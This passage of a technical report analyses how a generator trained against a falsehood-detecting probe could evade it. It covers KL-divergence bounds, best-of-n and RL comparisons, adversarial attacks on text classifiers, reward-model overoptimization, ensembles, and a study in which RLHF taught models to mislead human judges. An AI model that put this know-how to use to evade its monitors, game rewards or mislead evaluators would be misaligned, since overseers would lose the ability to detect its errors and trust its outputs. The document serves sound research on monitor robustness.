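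Monitoring differs from image generation in two ways. First, the theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change in the generator. This was impractical, so they alternated single training steps instead. An engineer who refits a probe once a month is much further from the ideal, and between refits the generator only has to satisfy the old inequality. Second, real images stay the same during training, but a policy writes both the good texts and the bad ones. It can therefore close the gap by making its good texts resemble its bad ones, which the operator would first notice as a rise in false alarms.

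### The limit set by staying close to the start

None of these conditions takes account of how far the policy has to move. If training keeps the policy close to its starting version, texts that were once very rare cannot become common. Let A be the set of bad texts that the monitor misses, p the probability that the starting version writes a text in A, and q the same probability after training. Sorting texts into those inside A and those outside it discards information, so the KL divergence between the two sorted distributions cannot exceed the KL divergence between the full ones:

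q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

The left side equals q ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most ln 2, which gives

q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove this bound in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, along with a version for averages over many pairs of distributions. If undetected bad texts had a probability of one in a million at the start, ln(1/p) is 13.8. A policy that has moved by 5 nats then writes them at most 41% of the time, and one that has moved by 1 nat at most 12%. Solving the first inequality exactly, without rounding the entropy up to ln 2, lowers the 12% to 9.5% and barely changes the 41%. No general bound can improve on the exact solution, because a policy reaches it if training raises the probability of A as a whole and leaves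 the relative probabilities within A, and outside it, unchanged.

The bound gives little protection when p is large. With p = 0.1, it allows up to 74% of texts to be bad and undetected at 1 nat, and at 5 nats it exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. A policy can write undetected bad texts every time once it has moved by ln(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 for p = 10⁻⁶ but only 2.3 for p = 0.1. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a tighter bound for when p is large and the policy has moved only a little. With p = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, it gives 31%, compared with 34% from the simple bound.

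To rely on the bound, an operator has to know p, and very small values are hard to establish. If none of 10,000 sampled answers is an undetected bad text, p could still be about 0.0003 at 95% confidence, and the bound at 5 nats would then be 70%. The operator also has to measure the KL divergence over whole texts, because 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. Averaging over prompts can hide a large divergence on one of them. An average of 0.05 nats over 100 prompts could be 5 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest.

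In the two-dimensional example, if a generator writes only bad texts, shifting their centre by a distance d requires a change of at least d²/2 nats. Moving it from (2, 1) to (0, 1) takes at least 2 nats, and moving it to (0, 0), which defeats every linear probe, takes at least 2.5. If a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the minimum change needed to lower the bad texts' average score to that of the good texts depends only on the AUROC. It is about 1.6 nats for an AUROC of 0.894, the highest that a single Grounding Probe reached, and 5.4 nats for 0.99. A limit of 5 nats would therefore not rule out evasion of the Grounding Probe, provided that suitable bad texts exist.

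When training uses a KL penalty instead of a hard limit, the outcome can depend sharply on the penalty's weight, β. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the policy that maximises R − β·KL, where R is the reward. It multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(R/β), then normalises. If the reward is 1 for an undetected bad text and 0 for anything else, and the starting probability of writing an undetected bad text is p = 10⁻⁶, the best policy writes such texts about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

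Actual training may stop well short of that optimum. If a set of texts has probability 10⁻⁶ under the policy, 100,000 sampled answers have only about a 10% chance of including one of them, unless training has already made such texts more likely. A reward that rises gradually as the probe's score falls can make them more likely, because it also reinforces texts that come close to passing.

Raising β can also suppress the improvement that training is meant to produce. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a penalty strong enough to preserve response quality left almost none of it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the KL constraint stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the starting version is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted agent would do. They consider current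 systems too weak to show this exact failure, though an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that it matters in practice. The bound above has a similar weakness, since it constrains the policy only to the extent that the starting version gives the unwanted behaviour a low probability.

### Prompting, sampling and training

A generator that is only prompted to evade the probe, with no access to the probe's scores, gets one attempt per answer. Its chance of success is p, measured with that prompt.

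Someone with access to the scores can instead draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it moves the output distribution by

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 the right side is 3.6 nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had used as an equality, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when every text is so unlikely that the n samples almost never contain duplicates.

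Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of a text by at most n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so the two methods can differ greatly at the same KL divergence. The table compares them for two starting probabilities. A starting probability of 0.06 would arise if a fifth of the generator's answers were false and the probe missed 30% of those.

| Method | Undetected bad texts if p = 10⁻⁶ | Undetected bad texts if p = 0.06 |
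|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.0001% | 6% |
| Best of 100 | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, upper limit at 3.6 nats | 31% | 100% |

If the probe already misses a fair share of bad texts, choosing among 100 samples is enough to evade it, and training the generator adds almost nothing. But sampling hardly helps when the missed texts are extremely rare, and only training could make them common.

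The last row is an upper bound, and real training is likely to fall below it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n sampling approaches the best reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reinforcement learning generally raised the reward less per nat than best-of-n sampling did. But it also tends to move the policy much further from the starting model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A trained policy at 10 nats may therefore not evade a probe better than best-of-n sampling at 4 nats, because some of that movement may have changed its writing in ways that do not affect the probe's score.

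## Adversarial attacks on text classifiers

The easier it is to find bad texts that a probe misses, the more a generator can exploit them. Researchers have studied the same problem in ordinary text classifiers since the spam filters of the early 2000s. They call an altered text an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it but people would still give it the original label.

### Why rewording can change a verdict

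A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the labels in its training data, including features that merely accompany a label. In the SNLI dataset, for example, pairs of sentences are labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word most strongly associated with contradiction is "nobody". In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put this word in front of second sentences that did follow from the first, and one classifier labelled 99.4% of them contradictions. The word had almost the same effect on a classifier they had not used to find it, probably because both had learned from the same data.

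*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial examples in image recognition to features that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples instead exploit blind spots in one model's weights. Refitting a classifier on the same data may remove a blind spot, but the new classifier will probably learn a brittle but predictive feature again.

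For news classifiers, the accompanying feature is often style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which stylistic features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but fake from real news poorly (0.46). A classifier that relies on style may therefore detect the kind of outlet more than whether the article is true, and changing an article's tone can change its classification even if every claim stays the same.

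### From character edits to synonyms

Early attacks changed single characters. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each possible edit would increase the classifier's error, and selected edits on that basis. Changing about 4% of the characters usually made a news-topic classifier choose the wrong topic. People's accuracy at identifying the topic was less than two percentage points lower on the altered texts than on the originals.

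*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, a program that attacks a text classifier by replacing influential words with near-synonyms. It needs only the classifier's scores. One of its targets was a fake-news classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. TextFooler reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 19% by changing about 12% of the words, using an average of 4,400 queries per article.

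Wallace and colleagues looked for short sequences that would cause a classifier to mislabel any input. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. The words made no sense together, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect such sequences.

### What the re-evaluations found

The high success rates for synonym attacks depended on a loose definition of success. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure", and a grammar checker found more errors in half of the altered texts than in their originals. The researchers then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the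 meaning was the same, and blocked changes that introduced grammatical errors. Across five datasets, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the drop came from requiring each new word to be close in meaning to the old one. Without that rule, 53–87% of attacks succeeded.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96–99% of the successful attacks by four synonym-substitution programs changed the meaning of the text. They had people rate single substitutions, then calculated how often every substitution in an attack would be acceptable. People who saw TextFooler's substitutions in context judged 24% of them acceptable. If an attack needs three substitutions and each is independently acceptable at that rate, all three are acceptable in 0.24³, or 1.4%, of cases.

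That standard is strict, because one poor synonym may not change the label of a whole text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested the label by asking 378 people whether reviews were positive or negative. They labelled about 72% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 89% of the originals. They also recognised 60% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer. Most attacks therefore preserved the reviewer's opinion but would have looked suspicious to a reader.

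The right standard for a monitor depends on what the writer needs to preserve. Someone spreading a false claim needs to keep it false and believable, but can change its exact meaning.

### Classifiers of credibility

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA to test attacks on four kinds of classifier. These detect hyperpartisan news, propaganda in single sentences, rumours in Twitter threads, and claims that contradict accompanying evidence from Wikipedia. Eight attack programs tried to change the verdicts of four models on about 400 texts per task. The programs could see the models' scores and send as many queries as they liked. Each attack gets a score of its own:

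BODEGA score = change of verdict (1 or 0) × similarity in meaning × similarity in characters

An attack that changes the verdict by turning the text into something quite different therefore scores close to 0.

On each task, the program with the highest average score changed the verdict on 90% of news articles, 84% of propaganda texts, 83% of factual claims and 62% of rumour threads. These figures count changes in either direction. Threads may be harder to attack because they consist of many posts, each with its own signs of credibility.

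Fact checking is the task most like that of an observer probe that reads an answer together with its sources. But the attack programs could alter the evidence as well as the claim, whereas an operator who retrieves the documents controls their contents. Some successful attacks were also useless to an attacker because they changed the meaning of the text. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring attacks on the smallest model in each task. Five of the fact-checking attacks substantially changed the meaning, for example by altering a name or a number. None of the propaganda-detection attacks did, apparently because that classifier relied on style.

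More recent attacks use language models to rewrite the whole text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) tests such rewrites on BODEGA. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) also uses language models as the classifiers. It asks three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, not trained for the task, whether news articles are real or fake. The attacks use a language model to rewrite fake news in the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and real news in the style of a tabloid. Accuracy fell to 56–69% of its original value on average, and under the strongest attack it was below chance for every model on every dataset. Llama-3-8B's accuracy, for instance, fell from 87% to 37% on one dataset, while its confidence stayed near 95%. An operator who sent only low-confidence articles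 to a human reviewer would have missed most of these errors.

Accuracy does not show how many fake articles passed as real. If half of the articles were fake, an accuracy of 37% means that at least 26% of the fake ones passed, even if the model misjudged every real one. Many of the other errors may have been real articles labeled fake. In a separate test, rewriting articles in a sensational or emotional style hurt the models' performance far more than rewriting them in a neutral one, possibly because it made real news resemble fake news. The models might also handle sensational text badly on any task, but the experiment did not check this.

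In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested how often volunteers and the language model Llama 3.3 could fool a classifier that separated accounts of real experiences from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86. Both rewrote accounts to reverse the classifier's verdict, and saw its confidence after each of up to ten attempts. Llama made 91% of invented accounts pass as truthful, and the volunteers 53%. Independent readers found that Llama's versions matched summaries of the accounts as well as the originals did. Llama made only 4% of truthful accounts look invented, compared with 52% for the volunteers. The researchers conclude that Llama applied generic changes that signal truth.

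Even so, the classifier's AUROC on the language model's versions was 0.77. Most invented accounts had crossed the threshold, but the classifier still tended to rate them as less truthful than the real ones, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of them. The AUROC may overstate how well the classifier would perform in ordinary use, because the experiment included only accounts that it had first judged correctly with at least 80% confidence.

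### Defences and their guarantees

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data, and developers can apply the same idea to monitors for AI agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of character edits from 98% to 69%, and their classifier also became slightly more accurate on ordinary text. Morris and colleagues found no significant gain against synonym attacks, but Hauser and colleagues used a similar method to reduce TextFooler's success rate from 90% to 30% on restaurant and other service reviews, and from 85% to 52% on news topics. The results may differ because Morris and colleagues added a fixed set of altered texts, while the other two groups generated new ones throughout training.

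Hauser and colleagues then added a vote. Their system makes eight versions of each text, replaces 40% of the words in each with randomly chosen similar ones, and adds up the classifier's outputs for all eight. This lowered TextFooler's success rate to about 4% on both datasets and reduced accuracy on unaltered text by less than one percentage point. But they describe the vote as reversing attacks that had worked on the single classifier. A program that searched for changes that fool the vote itself might succeed more often.

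Neither defence guarantees anything about attacks that nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing does, because it limits how far a given number of edits can shift a vote. In one simple form, each random version keeps k of the text's n words and hides the rest. If an attacker replaces r words, the probability that a version contains none of them is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Such versions look the same as before the attack, so their votes cannot change. The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. If a share v of the versions originally flags the text, the majority still flags it after the attack whenever

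v − (1 − q) > ½

Suppose a text has 100 words and each version keeps 10. To guarantee the verdict against one replaced word, the classifier must flag more than 60% of the versions. For five replaced words, it must flag more than 92%. The guarantee can cover at most six replacements, because seven could change the verdict even if the classifier flagged every version. Keeping only 5 words per version raises the limit to 12 replacements, but a classifier that sees so few words will make more mistakes on ordinary text. The operator also has to estimate v from many sampled versions, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

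This certificate has a serious drawback for detecting falsehoods, because it covers every replacement word, including one that changes the meaning. The sentences "Marie Curie was born in 1867" and "Marie Curie was born in 1871" differ by one word. If either has a certificate for one replacement, the classifier must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. A certificate restricted to synonyms avoids the problem. Interval bound propagation can provide one by calculating limits on the scores that all permitted substitutions could produce, but Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that such methods did not scale to large models and datasets.

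Larger models are more accurate but not reliably harder to attack. The table lists the models in order of size and shows the highest BODEGA score that any program reached against each one when trying to pass non-credible text as credible. Lower scores mean a more robust classifier.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
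| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was the most robust on three of the four tasks, but the models differed in more than size. Przybyła and colleagues trained the two Gemma models at reduced numerical precision and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have affected their robustness. All four models are also small by 2026 standards.

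### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text have to work on text from generators that keep changing. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) tested existing detectors on text from 17 recent language models. Detectors with AUROCs above 0.9 on older benchmarks did much worse, although the test did not train any generator to evade them. Some developers also prepare for deliberate evasion. RADAR, for example, was trained against an adversary that paraphrased text.

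A company may also want its generator's text to be easy for its own detector to recognise. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, trained generators for this purpose with a method called PUPPET. The generator writes five answers to each prompt, and each answer receives the score

S = α·z(detector score) + (1 − α)·z(quality score)

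where z puts the two scores on a common scale and α, set to 0.5, is the weight on detectability. The answers with the highest and lowest S then serve as the chosen and rejected answers for DPO.

On essays by Llama-3-8B, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.99, and the average grade another language model gave the essays rose from 6.77 to 7.19 out of 9. Rewarding detectability alone made the answers worse. Most of the improvement came within the first few thousand examples, and a training run took one to two hours on a single GPU. Paraphrasing the text afterwards lowered the AUROC by only 0.012 on average, compared with up to 0.49 for watermarks, which mark text by statistically biasing the choice of words.

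PUPPET trains the generator to cooperate with the detector, but it also shows how easily training can change a fixed classifier's score without lowering text quality. Saito and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, on the opposite case, in which the generator is trained to evade the detector.

The effect was largely specific to the detector that supplied the reward. The average AUROC of one detector, MAGE, rose by 0.010 when MAGE supplied the reward but fell by 0.007 when another detector supplied it. If the same holds for evasion, a second monitor whose scores aren't used in training could still detect much of what the first one misses.

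### Editing a text and writing a new one

An attacker who edits a given text has to keep most of it, but a generator has no original to preserve. To mislead a reader about Curie's age, it can give the wrong birth year, write that she turned twenty in 1891, or build a whole paragraph around the error. If the purpose allows, it can also choose another falsehood that the probe misses. Morris and colleagues measured success rates of 5–15% under strict rules, but those rates apply to close variants of a particular text. A generator can use any text that serves the same purpose, so its success rate could be higher.

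The attack programs often queried the classifier hundreds or thousands of times for a single text. A policy trained against a probe can apply what it learned from the scores of earlier answers to new prompts, without a new search for each text.

Certificates based on the number of replaced words do not cover complete rewrites. A certificate for six replacements guarantees that the classifier will give the same verdict only on texts that differ from the flagged one in at most six words. A new paragraph can make the same false claim with almost none of the same words.

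## Reward models and what happens when a generator is trained to please them

Developers have for years trained generators on scores from another model, called a reward model, to make chatbots more helpful. A reward model's design is close to that of an observer probe.

### A linear score on a fine-tuned network

To build a reward model, a developer takes a language model and replaces its output layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with a scalar head, which gives a single number. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe this as the typical design. In the version used in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), the head is a linear layer on the final activations h, so the reward is

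r = w·h + b

A reward model computes its score with the same formula as a linear probe, except that a high score means that the text is good. Developers usually fit it to pairs of answers, assuming that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, that probability is 73%. The reward model's weights then stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text, as with an observer probe.

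The main difference is how much of the network the labels can change. Developers usually fine-tune the whole reward model, which can mean billions of parameters. The Grounding Probe fits 512 weights and a constant, and leaves the observer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' own design is in between. They put a linear head on features from the middle of the network and freeze the encoder that computes those features, but they still train the layers below it.

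### Whether a probe is harder to exploit

A probe's small size could make it harder to exploit. A reward model with billions of trainable parameters can pick up accidental patterns in its preference data, and a policy can then learn to produce them. A probe has far fewer parameters to fit to those patterns. It also reads activations from a model trained on much more varied text than any preference dataset contains, so the activations may remain informative on the unusual texts that a policy writes late in training.

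But a linear probe can only reweight the observer's existing activations. If the observer represents confident writing and well-supported writing in much the same way, the probe may struggle to tell them apart, whereas fine-tuning the observer could separate the two.

There is a little evidence that a score from an unmodified network can fail as a target. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a small robotics experiment in which researchers selected a robot's movements by a score computed from features of its control network. The selected movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, compared with all four without selection. The features did carry information about success in a small pilot. However, four trials are very few, and the features came from the network that controlled the robot, not from an outside observer.

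Experiments with reward models cannot answer the question, because a larger fine-tuned network has both more knowledge and more fitted parameters. A small probe on a large observer uses the observer's knowledge without the extra fitted parameters.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a generator against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model.

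The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimization. With d = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score improves early, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

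Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is 4 nats, and the gain is back to zero at d = α/β = 4, which is 16 nats. The table converts these distances into numbers of samples with the usual best-of-n formula.

| d | KL in nats | Samples per answer | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
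| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 2.61 |

The reinforcement-learning curve would not peak until d = 20, or about 400 nats. Reinforcement learning is therefore slower per nat, but this does not make it safer. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each method, and the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

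Part of the gap between the scores comes from ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed error, choosing high proxy scores also selects for lucky errors. On average, the true score then rises by only this share of the proxy's rise:

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error)

If the error variance is one third of the true score's variance, the share is 75%. But the true score never falls under this model, so this noise cannot explain the second half of the curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

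Larger proxies lost less of the gain. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

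That last result may not hold for newer generators. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they did not think either policy could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that their curves may not apply to policies that can.

The curves also give a rough estimate of how much replacing the proxy during training would help. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. At the peak in the example (d = 20), four stages would raise the gain from 5 to about 12. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant across stages, and did not test it.

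Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods, such as DPO, that train a policy directly on preferences. With GPT-4's judgments as the true score, the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

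### How much optimization the labels can support

A newer set of experiments links the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true score, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting K near ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, that is 12.6 nats if every answer is relevant, but only 5.7 if one in a thousand is.

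To test the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased M from 600 to 300,000. The highest true gain for each proxy was nearly linear in √ln M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit was slightly looser when they added realistic noise to the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

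The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a label on one answer gives no information about an unlabelled one. Real reward models and probes generalise to new answers, and an observer also has knowledge from its own training. The recommended K is therefore not a safety limit for a probe. Aouad and colleagues also optimised by selecting or reweighting up to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, without training a policy, so they did not test their proxies on texts that only training could have made common.

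### Ensembles and the errors their members share

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that few texts will fool all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine five models. One takes the average and one the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

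combined score = mean − λ · variance

If four models give an answer a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3, the mean is 1 and the lowest score is −3. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. An answer that exploits the errors of four models can therefore do well under the mean, but not under the other two rules.

With best-of-n sampling, both cautious rules removed over-optimization up to 12,500 samples. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules did not prevent over-optimization on their own, but they did when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

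Results on human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained some ensembles of reward models that shared their pretraining, the initial training on general text, and others that were pretrained separately. They then used the ensembles and single reward models to choose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summaries to the generator's ordinary ones 90% of the time for the ensemble with separate pretraining, 87.3% for the one with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for single models. All the reward models were about equally accurate before optimization, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown which ones would fail in different ways.

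Even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately, they shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summarization models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries. Those trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. A generator trained against a falsehood probe could likewise become vague, since vague sentences contain little that the probe could flag.

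Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors reduce the value of additional members. If J equally noisy models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors. With ρ = 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2. In a small test with real models, four were worth about 1.5. Five models together did choose correct answers to maths problems slightly more often than single ones, by 2.8 percentage points, but the generator solved only 3% of the problems, so this test says little about stronger generators.

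Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates lists by the same amount, the variance of their scores does not change, so a penalty on variance has no effect. Detecting the error requires comparing the scores with outside evidence of quality. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that in training, the true reward approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/√n as the number of reward models n grows, but only if their errors have no common bias.

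*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a generator on the average judgment of four language models, including the generator itself. The generator's accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell, while the average judgment kept rising.

Several probes on one observer are most like an ensemble of linear heads on a shared network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three such heads reduced over-optimization compared with a single reward model. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensemble members with their own small sets of added weights resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in their heads. Together, these results suggest that more probes on one observer would help somewhat, and that probes on separately trained observers would help more.

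### Reward models trained on their own failures

A developer can search for a reward model's errors and correct them instead of adding models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a policy to find poor, unusual answers that receive high rewards. They then add those answers to the reward model's training data. Their method found such answers even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Policies trained with the corrected reward models exploited them less, and training was more stable.

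*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on hardened reward models also tended to stay closer to their starting version. In one comparison, a language-model judge preferred such a policy in 57.7% of cases and the untrained generator in 37.3%. Stronger adversarial training gave no significant further improvement. The judge's preference is more useful evidence than closeness to the starting version, which could mean only that a policy learned less. However, the judge may share some of the reward model's errors.

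### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score at a given KL divergence was no better with the penalty than without it, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which the KL penalty gives almost no protection. It treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). In that case, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than before.

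To see why, suppose the probability that the starting version writes a text with a reward above t is either 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed). The policy writes such texts more often but otherwise matches the starting version. In both rows of the table, these texts add at least 100 to the average reward.

| Reward of the rare texts (t) | How often the policy writes them | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
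|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 nats | about 100 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | about 100 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the same average reward by writing ever rarer texts with ever larger errors. Nearly all its other answers stay unchanged, and the KL divergence approaches zero. With the light tail, the divergence stays high. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, a weak enough KL penalty leads to arbitrarily useful policies. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

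The two open reward models tested appeared mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-reward token sequences also found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The proof shows that a harmful policy exists under a heavy tail, but not that training would find it.

A bounded reward rules out this failure. A probe's probability cannot exceed 1, so using it as the reward is safer in this respect than using the raw score s. But the bound does not prevent ordinary evasion, which requires little KL divergence from the starting model if that model already often writes falsehoods that the probe misses.

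### Wrong answers that convince people

Reward models usually stand in for human judgment, so a policy that learns to exploit one might also become better at misleading people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two generators of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Nobody instructed either generator to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving.

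For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on human evaluations of similar arguments or on general preferences from the Chatbot Arena website. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests. The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

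| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

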